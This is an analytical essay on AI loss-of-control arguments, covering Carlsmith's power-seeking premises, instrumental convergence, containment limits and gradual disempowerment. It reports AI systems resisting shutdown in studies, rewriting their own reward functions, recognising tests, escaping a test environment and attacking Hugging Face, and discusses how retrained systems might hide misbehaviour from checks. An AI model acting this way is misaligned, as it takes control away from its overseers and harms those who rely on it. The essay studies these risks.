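People who don't control their future can be in very different situations, depending on whether someone else controls it. Suppose a village lies on an undammed river. The villagers can't control the floods, but they can build a wall, and the timing of the floods won't depend on their progress. If a hostile army builds a dam upstream, the villagers still don't control the floods, but the army does. It can watch them work and release the water when it would do the most harm.

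The sociologist Max Weber included this problem in his definition of power as people's chance of realising their will "even against the resistance of others" (quoted in Who Rules America's *Studying Power*). A country might have 30 points of control over its schools when nobody resists, but almost none against a rival that counters every move. Dealing with a rival does have one advantage, because the villagers may be able to bargain with the army, which they can't do with the river.

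Assadi complains that writers often contrast a future that humanity chooses with extinction or an AI takeover, and overlook the possibility that nobody will choose the future. These outcomes call for different remedies. If the danger is competition between human groups, an agreement between them might end it, but people could agree completely and still lose to an AI system with its own goals.

Chin and colleagues describe a 2024 paper by Bales that identifies three ways an AI takeover could disempower people. AI systems may actively exercise power over people, which he calls domination. They may also undermine people's power to get what they want, or play the key role in determining humanity's future. Only domination clearly involves a rival, since AI systems competing on behalf of different owners could disempower people in the other two ways without any of them aiming to rule.

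A rival may also deprive people of the freedom from a master that they had when nobody was in charge. A woman adrift on a raft, for example, goes wherever the current takes her. If a ship picks her up, its captain decides when she eats, where she sleeps and where she lands. She can't have lost control over her destination, because she had none, and the ship may even take her somewhere better. But in Philip Pettit's terms, she has gained a master.

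### Temporary and permanent loss

Many losses of control in history have been temporary. Dictators die, and children grow up to disagree with their parents. Even the farming societies that replaced hunter-gatherers changed greatly with the industrial revolution.

*Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* describes how this could change after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Most new beings would probably be AI systems, and people could choose their preferences. With good enough technology, people could probably choose their biological children's preferences too, so values could pass unchanged from one generation to the next. Assadi adds that AI systems need not age or die, that digital error correction might preserve a detailed record of their goals indefinitely, and that people might be able to reset any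 system whose goals had drifted. Whoever controlled such systems could keep that control for a very long time, leaving everyone else little chance of regaining theirs.

Humans could lose control permanently even without a ruler. Assadi suggests that if technology eventually stopped changing, the practices that competition favoured at that point might remain dominant indefinitely, because no later invention would displace them the way industry displaced the practices of farming societies.

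These possibilities are speculative, and perfect copying may not guarantee permanence. Americans have preserved the exact words of their constitution for more than two centuries and still disagree about what it requires. An AI system with unchanging goals would also have to interpret those goals in situations that nobody foresaw when choosing them.

Still, how long a loss of control lasts can matter as much as how much control people start with. If a country lost control of its schools for ten years, the loss would affect that decade's pupils, but a permanent loss would affect every later generation too. Even if people have only 5 points of control over something important, losing them permanently could be worse than losing 30 points for a year. So the claim that humans have never had much control is not very reassuring if they could permanently lose the little they have.

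### Whose control, over what, and compared with when?

The objection that humans never had full control doesn't show that they can't lose control, but it does show that "humanity will lose control" is an incomplete warning. Any claim about control has to specify who has it and over what. A claim about losing control also has to specify a comparison, either with an earlier time or with what people could otherwise have had.

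The answers can reverse the conclusion. Most people in India have much more control over their government than people there had in 1850, while the East India Company has lost all its control. Asking whether "humans" gained or lost control of India over that period would make little sense.

A complete warning might be that OpenAI's staff will be less able to stop the company's agents within an hour in 2030 than they were in 2026, or that voters will have less influence over working hours in 2050 than voters had in 2000. Researchers could look for evidence on each, and might find that one was true and the other false. Some warnings, as in the replies to Garfinkel, are about control that nobody has had yet. With no earlier time to compare with, whoever gives such a warning has to show that people could have gained that control.

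## Does the argument for an AI takeover depend on humans being in control now?

Many people who warn about losing control of AI have in mind a takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive power against human wishes. The argument for a takeover rests on few assumptions about how much control humans have, so the warning may hold even if humans never had control.

### From Wiener to the gorilla problem

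Norbert Wiener gave an early version of the argument in the journal *Science* in 1960. He worried about machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that people don't have the information to intervene before the action is complete. He wrote that anyone who uses such a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His argument assumes only that people choose the purpose, so it would apply even if nobody had ever managed to interrupt a machine.

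In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how the builders of an AI system far more capable than themselves could make it do what they wanted. He called this the "control problem" and compared it to that of an employer whose employee has different interests. Employers can watch employees and dismiss them, but an AI system might behave well while it was weak and stop once it was strong enough to get away with it. Bostrom divided the possible solutions into limiting what the system can do and shaping what it wants. He was describing control that people would have to achieve, so the fact that nobody has it yet doesn't weaken his argument.

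Stuart Russell calls his version of the argument the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now survive only where humans let them. Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. Gorillas could decide where to feed and sleep, even though they never controlled evolution, and they lost much of that freedom when humans cleared the forests.

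In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) discusses a version of the analogy that uses chimpanzees and calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. A human without tools or education might also do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so intelligence alone may not explain human dominance.

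### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report sets out the argument in enough detail to check each step. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, and now works at Anthropic on the constitution for its Claude models, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*. The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do if they gained power over people. Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

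| By 2070: | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% |
| 2. People will have strong incentives to build them. | 80% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use. | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
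| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. | 40% |
| 6. The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. | 95% |

The six figures multiply to about 5 per cent. In May 2022, Carlsmith said his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent, but the original figures remain in the report.

He advises readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", and he got totals from about 1 to 40 per cent using low and high values for the premises. The total is a product of six guesses, so small changes in them can change it a lot. If all six probabilities were equal, each would have to be about 61 per cent to give his original total, and raising each to 68 per cent would double it.

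*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that breaking the risk down this way may bias estimates downwards, because it focuses on how a catastrophe could happen instead of how people would reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Carlsmith partly agrees. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the overall estimate, and AI could also disempower people even if one of the premises were false. But he also worries about upward bias, because most of the people he discusses these issues with were already concerned about them. His overall estimate is one well-informed person's guess, and his list of premises is more useful because it shows where people disagree.

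In 2021, he thought existing AI systems either did not plan in the relevant sense or did not understand their strategic situation. He gave a 20 per cent chance that there would be no strong incentive to build systems that did both, mainly because they might not be very useful. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, which removes much of the reason for that doubt. The commercial success of these agents is much weaker evidence about whether they will seek power.

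### Why different goals can lead to the same behaviour

The claim that systems would seek power rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some means are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom, building on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, listed five: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's abilities, developing technology and acquiring resources. Russell gives the example of a robot that must fetch coffee, which it can't do if someone has switched it off. Similarly, an agent whose goal is to maximise sales has a reason to prevent its owner from retraining it to minimise complaints, because the retraining will probably reduce sales.

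A simple calculation shows why this might hold for many goals. Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and reach any of nine others. If its ranking of the ten outcomes is random, there is a nine in ten chance that the best one requires it to keep running. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally in 2021 that, for most reward functions, an agent does best by keeping its options open.

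Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges. One reason for caution, shown by the calculation above, is that developers don't choose goals at random. If they manage to train an agent to prefer switching off when asked, it will have no reason to pursue the other nine outcomes. Training also may not produce an agent that always acts optimally. The theorems show that power is useful for many goals, but whether trained systems will pursue it depends on how they are trained.

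In one experiment that Carlsmith describes, OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps around them. The hiders locked away ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could use them to get over walls. This is a clear example of agents learning to acquire resources, but it happened in a small world where nobody was trying to discourage it.

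A common objection is that plenty of intelligent people don't seek power. Carlsmith replies that whether people seek power depends on how hard it is to get. Most people won't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A system with much greater abilities might find many kinds of power that easy to get.

Carlsmith takes more seriously the possibility that training produces systems that never consider such plans. He imagines an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, during certain storms, wrongly sends electricity only to town A. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system doesn't hack into other computers or resist correction. He suspects it would be hard to build a system that understood how useful seeking power would be for its goal and still consistently ignored that option. The philosophers Bales,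 D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise present the argument as showing that dangerous power-seeking is likely only under certain assumptions. OpenAI's training stopped Astra from attacking a planted target in tests, but the company's next model was worse at staying within its authorised tasks.

### Why an opponent is harder to correct

If the system running the grid does not seek power, the power it already has limits the harm it can do, and engineers can repair it. Carlsmith compares this kind of harm to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Computer viruses and germs are more like a system that seeks power because they copy themselves, but they don't plan how to defeat the people fighting them.

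Ashby's table game shows how much an opponent's ability to adapt matters. When D picks a row first and R then picks a column, R can get any outcome it wants. Suppose instead that R moves first. If D then picks a row at random, R still gets outcome *a* one time in three. But if D sees R's choice and wants to prevent *a*, R never gets it. The table and the available moves haven't changed, but R has lost its influence because D can now adapt to its moves.

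An opponent also makes tests less informative. If engineers mend a pipe and it stays dry for a year, they have good reason to think the repair worked. If they retrain an AI system that had been hiding files and then find no hidden files, the system may have stopped hiding files or become better at hiding them. People can usually improve their control by trial and error when a process isn't working against them, but with an opponent they may draw the wrong conclusions from their tests.

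### The argument without the word "control"

Carlsmith's six premises don't use the word "control", but their use of "power" could be ambiguous in the same way. The table below restates each premise in terms of what people and AI systems can do, and shows whether it would fail if the prior-control objection were correct.

| Premise | Would it fail if humans had never been in control? |
|---|---|
| Companies will be able to build AI systems that plan, and that outdo the best people at activities such as science and hacking. | No. It concerns what engineers can build. |
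| Companies and governments will gain a lot from building them. | No. Competition that nobody directs could make it more likely. |
| It will be much easier to build systems that would take money, computers or influence against their makers' wishes than ones that wouldn't, and the dangerous ones will still look attractive. | No. If developers have little influence over what systems learn, it is more likely. |
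| People will use some of these dangerous systems, which will do enormous damage. | No. Poor coordination would make it more likely. |
| People will fail to stop them, and nearly everyone will permanently lose the ability to affect what happens. | Only if people have no such ability now. |
| This will destroy most of the value that the future could have had. | Partly. It depends on what the future would otherwise have been like. |

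Only the premise that people will fail to stop the systems involves people losing something. It requires them to have some power now, but not to have mastered technology or chosen the course of history. Workers can strike, voters can remove a government, and the owner of a data centre can cut off its electricity. An AI system could take these abilities away even if people have never had full control.

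If the objection is correct, a takeover may even be more likely. Carlsmith's main reply to the chimpanzee analogy is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people can shape many aspects of the AI systems they build. If Lee is right that engineers merely introduce variations and the environment determines which ones spread, people are closer to the chimpanzees' position. Someone who accepts Lee's view therefore needs a separate reason to think AI systems won't seek power.

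The objection has more force against the claim that a takeover would destroy the value of the future. Carlsmith compares the future after a takeover with the futures civilisation could realistically have had without one. If competition was going to lead to a future that almost nobody would have chosen, as Assadi thinks possible, a takeover might destroy less value, and Carlsmith's 95 per cent would be too high. But the people alive at the time could still lose their freedom or their lives. Carlsmith doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to rule over AI. He thinks sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, but he wants people to choose it knowingly.

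### How good is the evidence?

Most of the argument consists of predictions about how AI systems will behave, and critics say much of the literature supports such predictions poorly. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Several authors tied loss of control to machines becoming conscious, and few considered the infrastructure and companies that AI depends on. Carlsmith's version doesn't require consciousness, since a system can make plans without being conscious. The point about infrastructure is a fair challenge to anyone who predicts a takeover, because an AI system needs chips and electricity, which people currently supply.

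*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as a set of related claims. One of its preconditions is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

In October 2026, Risto Uuk and five colleagues published a more systematic check. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* examines 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Three of the six researchers rated each study on *construct validity* (whether it measured what it claimed to), *content validity* (whether it covered all of the property) and *external validity* (whether the results would hold outside the experiment). Some studies covered several properties, so the numbers in the table total 25.

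| Property | What it means | Studies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without supervision | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a goal that fits the training but not later use | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
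| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how developers reward it | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve some end | 7 | Weakly plausible |

Loss of control as a whole is also rated "weakly plausible", which means that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious weaknesses. The rating isn't an estimate of probability. For example, in one study of self-preservation, researchers put 16 models in invented crises and found that they resisted shutdown. But a model could keep pursuing its goal only by doing something harmful, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given. In a study of reward hacking, researchers trained models on tasks that were increasingly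 easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in fewer than 1 per cent of trials, but further training did not eliminate it.

No study got the top rating for external validity. The verdicts also depend on how strict the raters are. With stricter scoring, strategic deception would be the only property still counted as weakly plausible, while with more generous scoring, deception and agency would become "highly plausible". Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI training, so it seems unlikely that he set out to find the evidence weak.

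The main limitation is that Uuk and colleagues searched for studies only up to August 2025. The models they covered were available by the middle of that year and are older than those behind the incidents of 2026. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents acted for days on a real company's computers, which is better evidence of agency outside a laboratory than anything in the 19 studies. OpenAI has also admitted that it rewarded some agents for exploiting their surroundings, which strengthens the evidence on reward hacking. The verdict against situational awareness now looks doubtful, since Astra often showed signs of recognising a test, although this is only one part of situational awareness.

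The incidents are much weaker evidence about self-preservation, because none of the published accounts describes an agent that resisted being switched off or tried to keep power for later. The attack gave the clearest evidence of AI's ability to gain access to real-world systems, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists among the abilities that AI would have to improve greatly before humanity could lose control. Carlsmith expected a good number of "warning shots" before any enormous failure, and the 2026 incidents fit that description. His premise about a trillion dollars of damage would be true only if people failed to respond adequately to such warnings.

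### What mathematics rules out

Some researchers argue that controlling a highly capable system is impossible in principle. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people.

The proof is by contradiction. If such a checker existed, we could take any program that is harmless in itself and write a second program that runs the first and then, if the first ever finishes, does something harmful. The second program is harmful only if the first one finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether any program will eventually finish. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

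This theorem rules out a perfect checker, but it has little bearing on partial control. A checker could correctly identify many safe programs and reject every program it was unsure about. It would reject some harmless programs but never approve a harmful one. An operator could also stop every program after an hour, without predicting whether it would ever finish by itself. The theorem applies equally to superintelligence and to word processors, which people use safely enough.

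The result matters for anyone who hopes to prove that every future AI system is safe. A checker that approved only what it could prove safe might also reject all of today's most capable models, because their developers can prove very little about them. So the mathematics supports Lee's claim about complete control, but gives no reason to think that people have no control at all.

### Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

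*Control Inversion*, a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to the people who built them. Speed is one reason to take this seriously. If a company's staff worked 50 times as fast as its director, each of them would do 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary weeks, during her eight-hour day. She couldn't check most of their decisions, and anything she ordered in the morning might be out of date by lunchtime. She might still be able to close the company, but only if the staff had not arranged things to prevent it.

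A forum post, *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, goes further and claims that a system only needs to make decisions slightly more reliably than any group of people opposing it. Its example is a video game in which a team's odds of winning triple for every 1,500 points added to one player's rating. A player rated 12,000 points above average would make the odds about 6,561 to 1 (3<sup>8</sup>). But the teams in the game start with equal resources, whereas people currently own the data centres and power stations. A chess grandmaster who starts with only a king and two pawns can lose to an ordinary club player. The post also assumes its conclusion by defining intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition.

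In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that intelligence does not necessarily lead to power, because people can limit an AI system's power however capable it is. A company can give an agent only the permissions its task requires, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. They also doubt that organisations would give an important job to a system that had not proved reliable in less important ones. If they are right, an AI system could still have unintended goals, but people would usually be able to stop it.

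The incidents of 2026 give this view mixed support. People did stop the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents had already escaped from a test environment meant to contain them. A good record in minor jobs is weaker evidence if a system can tell that someone is testing it. Competing companies also have a reason to give their agents more permissions than is safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals are nevertheless among the best reasons to doubt that a takeover would succeed, and they depend on people being able to set and enforce limits. Lee can't use them to answer the takeover argument while also maintaining that humans never had any control.

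## Does the argument for gradual disempowerment depend on humans being in control now?

People could lose most of their influence even if no AI system tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary decisions by companies, governments and consumers could together lead to this, as each finds an AI system cheaper or better than a person. Every system might do what its owner asked. Circuit breakers and limits on an agent's permissions might then not help much, because there would be no disobedient system to stop.

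The argument starts from why institutions treat people as well as they do. People influence institutions on purpose by voting, striking or boycotting. But Kulveit and colleagues think people benefit even more, usually without noticing, from the fact that companies, governments and cultures can't function without human work and thought. If AI supplied that work and thought, this protection would weaken, and strikes and boycotts would become less effective too.

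### Why institutions serve people

A café sells people coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because someone pays them to work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. Earlier machines, such as the calculator, took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. If AI systems could do nearly all the work, wages would largely disappear, and so would most customers' money. Businesses would then make more of what AI-run companies buy, such as chips and power stations, and less of what households buy.

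Governments depend on people to pay taxes and to carry out orders as soldiers, police and officials. A ruler can't mistreat soldiers' families too badly, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated army would remove both limits.

Culture depends on people too, because they spread its ideas and customs. A sect that kills its members soon has nobody left to recruit new ones, which has limited how harmful a successful belief can be. If AI systems wrote, recommended and even read most of what circulated, a belief could keep spreading even if it ruined the people who held it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of a pattern that spreads easily through machines. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile character called Sydney. People posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the posts and articles entered the training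 data of later models. Users could then get other companies' models to imitate Sydney with a few lines of prompting.

One institution may not be able to make up for the failure of another. If people lost their wages, for example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the government for money when it no longer depended on them. AI companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to keep taxes and regulation light, and a country that restrained them might fall behind its rivals.

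Gradual disempowerment could leave people rich but with a shrinking share of economic and political decisions. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

### Handing over decisions

Paul Christiano described a related danger in *What failure looks like*. He thought machine learning would make people much better at getting what they can measure, but would not improve their ability to get what they want by as much. A city might train an AI system to reduce reported crime. The system could prevent burglaries, or it could make reporting them so tedious that victims gave up. As such systems became more capable, the official figures would keep improving while becoming a worse measure of how people's lives were going.

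Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, Christiano was describing what happens if developers fail to make AI systems do what people intend. In the comments, he said developers would more likely succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he thought the slow decline might last only a year or so before AI systems took over by force. Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that a half-aligned world would last. He expected that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI, and that people who could no longer correct their systems would go on to lose nearly everything.

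AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* is simpler. In it, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand most decisions to them. The systems may also manipulate people to gain control of decisions that nobody meant to hand over. Humans then lose control of the future, and the future turns out badly by human standards.

The argument's doubtful step is the inference that whoever makes most of the decisions has control. A navigation app chooses every turn, but the driver still chooses the destination. AI Impacts acknowledges that owning far superior software has not generally disempowered people. It also quotes an analogy by Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Unlike the driver, who can see whether she has reached her destination, the child can't tell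 which applicants have his interests at heart, because the dishonest ones interview just as well.

Another argument, from AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, is that AI could change technology and society too quickly for people to notice a problem, understand it and respond, just as good brakes are useless to a driver who has no time to press them. But AI might help people detect and respond to problems faster. AI Impacts also lists the counterargument that deliberate steering may not play a large role in whether civilisations survive. If it never has, people would lose little when events became too fast to steer.

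### Leverage and command

The prior-control objection is harder to answer for gradual disempowerment than for a takeover. The owner of a data centre can switch it off today, and an AI system that prevented this would take that ability from her. But nobody directs the economy or the culture now, so it is less clear what control people would lose over them.

David Manheim, who co-wrote the paper distinguishing control from oversight, raised the problem in a comment on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025). He pointed out that "disempowerment" implies losing control people now have, but writers on the subject don't clearly define that control. If most citizens of a democracy want a company to turn off a data centre, they can't reliably force it to, because the law protects the company, and even a very large majority couldn't do it quickly. Companies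 already ignore laws and wealth already buys power, and Manheim thought AI had little to do with either.

David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that AI had contributed in the last few years, as had older technologies that help turn money into influence. He sees gradual disempowerment largely as a continuation of historical trends. He said his co-author David Duvenaud would put more emphasis on what changes once humans become redundant.

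Duvenaud's emphasis suggests a better answer to Manheim, which is that people have leverage even without command. Someone has command if others carry out their decisions, and leverage if they can withhold something others need. On 24 October 1975, about 90 per cent of Icelandic women refused to work, in paid jobs or at home. Schools and factories closed or struggled to stay open, and parliament passed a law on equal pay the following year. The women did not command the economy or parliament, but they had partial control because they made the outcome they wanted more likely. They could not have done so if machines had been ready to replace them.

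People also stand to lose protections that leverage doesn't explain. The café's customer gets decent coffee because several cafés want her money, even if she has never thought of going elsewhere. Their competition protects her even though she controls nothing. People can lose this kind of protection even if they never had control, so the objection that humans never had control doesn't apply here.

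Leverage is also unevenly distributed. One worker who quits rarely changes anything, so leverage mostly belongs to groups that can act together. Small children and people too ill to work have hardly any, although many societies look after them.

### What a government loses when workers lose their jobs

Taxes show how a government could keep its revenue while its citizens lost their leverage. In the 38 mostly rich countries covered by OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025*, income taxes brought in an average of 36.4 per cent of tax revenue in 2023. Companies paid 11.9 points of that, which leaves about 24.5 from individuals. Social security contributions brought in roughly another quarter of tax revenue. Some personal income tax falls on pensions and investments, so suppose that taxes on work bring in €45 of every €100 of a typical country's tax revenue. Workers also pay much of the country's sales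 taxes out of their wages, so most of its revenue depends directly or indirectly on work.

According to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026), taxes on an average single worker without children came to 35.1 per cent of what she cost her employer in 2025. If she costs €60,000, the government receives about €21,000. Suppose her employer replaces her with an AI service that costs €20,000. The employer saves €40,000, and the government could recover its lost €21,000 by taking slightly more than half of that saving.

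Economists are already working on how governments could raise revenue if AI displaces human labour. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) suggest in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that taxes on consumption could then become a main source. In a shorter article, *The future of tax policy*, they add that governments might eventually want to tax the resources that very advanced AI systems accumulate.

Even if these taxes replaced all the lost revenue, the government would depend on different people for it. When taxes on work bring in €45 of every €100 the government collects, a strike by a tenth of all workers costs it about €4.50 of that €100 while the strike lasts. If those taxes bring in only €10, the same strike costs about €1. An AI company that pays €20 of every €100 could put far more pressure on the government by threatening to move abroad.

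The finance minister's reasons for spending money change too. When educating a child increased future tax revenue, even a minister who cared nothing for children had a reason to fund schools. Once AI has replaced workers, schools are only an expense to the budget. And if the replaced worker lives on a state income, the government gains leverage over her, because officials can threaten to stop paying it.

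### Have states treated people well because they needed them?

In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud said Western states had treated people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. In his view, schooling people and giving them a say in government made a country richer and stronger in war, so democracy spread through competition more than through moral progress.

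Some history supports him. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian and sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive partly because rulers relied on their subjects for taxes and soldiers. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, near the end of a war for which it had conscripted millions. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. The autocratic governments of South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, and both countries later became democracies.

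"Rentier states", which fund themselves from oil or similar income instead of taxing their people, also seem to fit. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, and it matters because a government that doesn't need its people may still keep them comfortable. Saudi citizens pay no tax on their wages and receive generous public services, but they can't vote out their rulers.

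But other history counts against Duvenaud's argument. Slave owners needed their slaves' labour and used violence to get it. After the Black Death made workers scarce across Europe in the fourteenth century, peasants in much of western Europe won higher wages and more freedom, but over the following centuries lords in much of eastern Europe tied peasants to the land. The Soviet Union needed its people as workers and soldiers as much as any democracy did. India, by contrast, gave every adult the vote in 1950, when most Indians were poor farmers who paid no income tax. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic.

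A ruler's need for people gives them leverage only if they can withhold what the ruler needs. Otherwise, it can be a reason to coerce them. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, suggests that good institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. But Norway still needs its people to teach, build and serve in its army. No state has ever been able to do without nearly all its people, so there is no historical evidence of what such a state would do.

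### Owners, voters and assistants

The main criticism of Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that some people will own the machines even if nobody needs people's work. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do, governments can tax those wages heavily and give the money to people. People with money also decide which films and books are worth making, so they keep much of their influence over culture.

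Duvenaud replies that ownership may not last. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly failed to share in the new wealth. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the aristocrats were overtaken by other people, and many stayed comfortable for generations. They also owned the old source of wealth, whereas today's shareholders already own parts of the AI companies. Duvenaud admits that he has no decisive argument that humans will fail to keep even a small share.

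But ownership gives little protection to the many people who own very little. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that power might become extremely concentrated, and doubts only that everyone would lose it. With truthful AI advisers, the few dozen people who lead the most powerful states and AI companies would see such a loss coming and could probably agree to prevent it. The author guesses that a future in which well-aligned AI disempowers all humans is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This criticism seems reasonable, because Kulveit and colleagues make a much better case that most people could lose their influence than that everyone could.

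People without property would still have votes, and votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs, as they do for pensioners. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to protect jobs but find that competition with other countries leaves them no practical way to do it. He also expects governments to restrict protest, because if 30 or 40 per cent of people had no work, they could block roads all day. Wiblin objected that having more time and AI helpers should make people more powerful. Duvenaud answered that governments would crack down for that reason, and that they would no longer need to let people move about freely to get to work. Pensioners' votes also count only because officials report the results honestly and soldiers obey the winner. If AI systems did those jobs, elections would depend on whoever instructed the systems.

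Well-aligned assistants could help people understand a complicated law or organise a campaign, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* says it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI, because it might decide more competently and less selfishly than people do. But an assistant that explains to a worker why her employer no longer needs her doesn't give her anything to bargain with. Assistants would help people most by enabling them to make agreements while they still have leverage.

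The other common reply is that people have raised these worries before. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, argues that the concern about the tax base is probably overstated and advises governments not to redesign their taxes on the assumption that income from work will fall. She may be right about the next few years. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI becoming better or cheaper than people at nearly everything, which no earlier machine did. If there is still plenty of valuable work that only people can do, they will keep much of their leverage.

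### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment show society sliding towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition. In these accounts every feedback loop makes things worse, but in real history people also organise, resist and change their minds. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through. Jedlička expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause major social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

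Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but they answer mainly that economic, political and cultural pressures would reinforce one another. Jedlička is right that this doesn't rule out successful resistance. But its timing would matter a great deal. Dockers can close a port by striking only while it can't run without them, so, as in Collingridge's dilemma, their best chance to bargain comes before most people have seen the harm.

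*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that timing is less of a concern because the process would be slow, so people could study it as it happened and respond better than they could now. GideonF explains why they might still fail, even if every AI system shut down when asked. Hospitals and food supplies might depend on the systems, so that switching them off would kill too many people. Companies that sometimes overruled their AI might lose to companies that never did. Each company would also prefer its rivals to switch off their AI first, so that it could overtake them before switching off its own.

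People might also not realise that anything was wrong. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can recognise a loss of income or political rights, but would judge a change in culture using preferences that culture itself shapes. Someone whose tastes had changed after years of AI-made entertainment would feel that she wanted different things. She could feel the same way after cultural change without AI, so it would be hard to tell from her satisfaction alone whether she had lost any influence.

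### Measuring human influence

To detect such losses, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, how much AI systems spend without supervision, how much popular content people still create, and how complex laws have become. Bollinger and colleagues recommend checking procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings for signs that an institution's use of AI is drifting. These suggestions are practical, but most of them measure how much AI does, which may not reflect how much influence people have, since a government could write all its laws without AI and still ignore its voters.

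*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) addresses influence more directly, with a scale from 0 (no meaningful human influence) to 1 (strong influence). A low score describes only one moment, and disempowerment is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to recover. The score doesn't show how influence is distributed, so a country run by ten people might in principle score as high as one run by millions.

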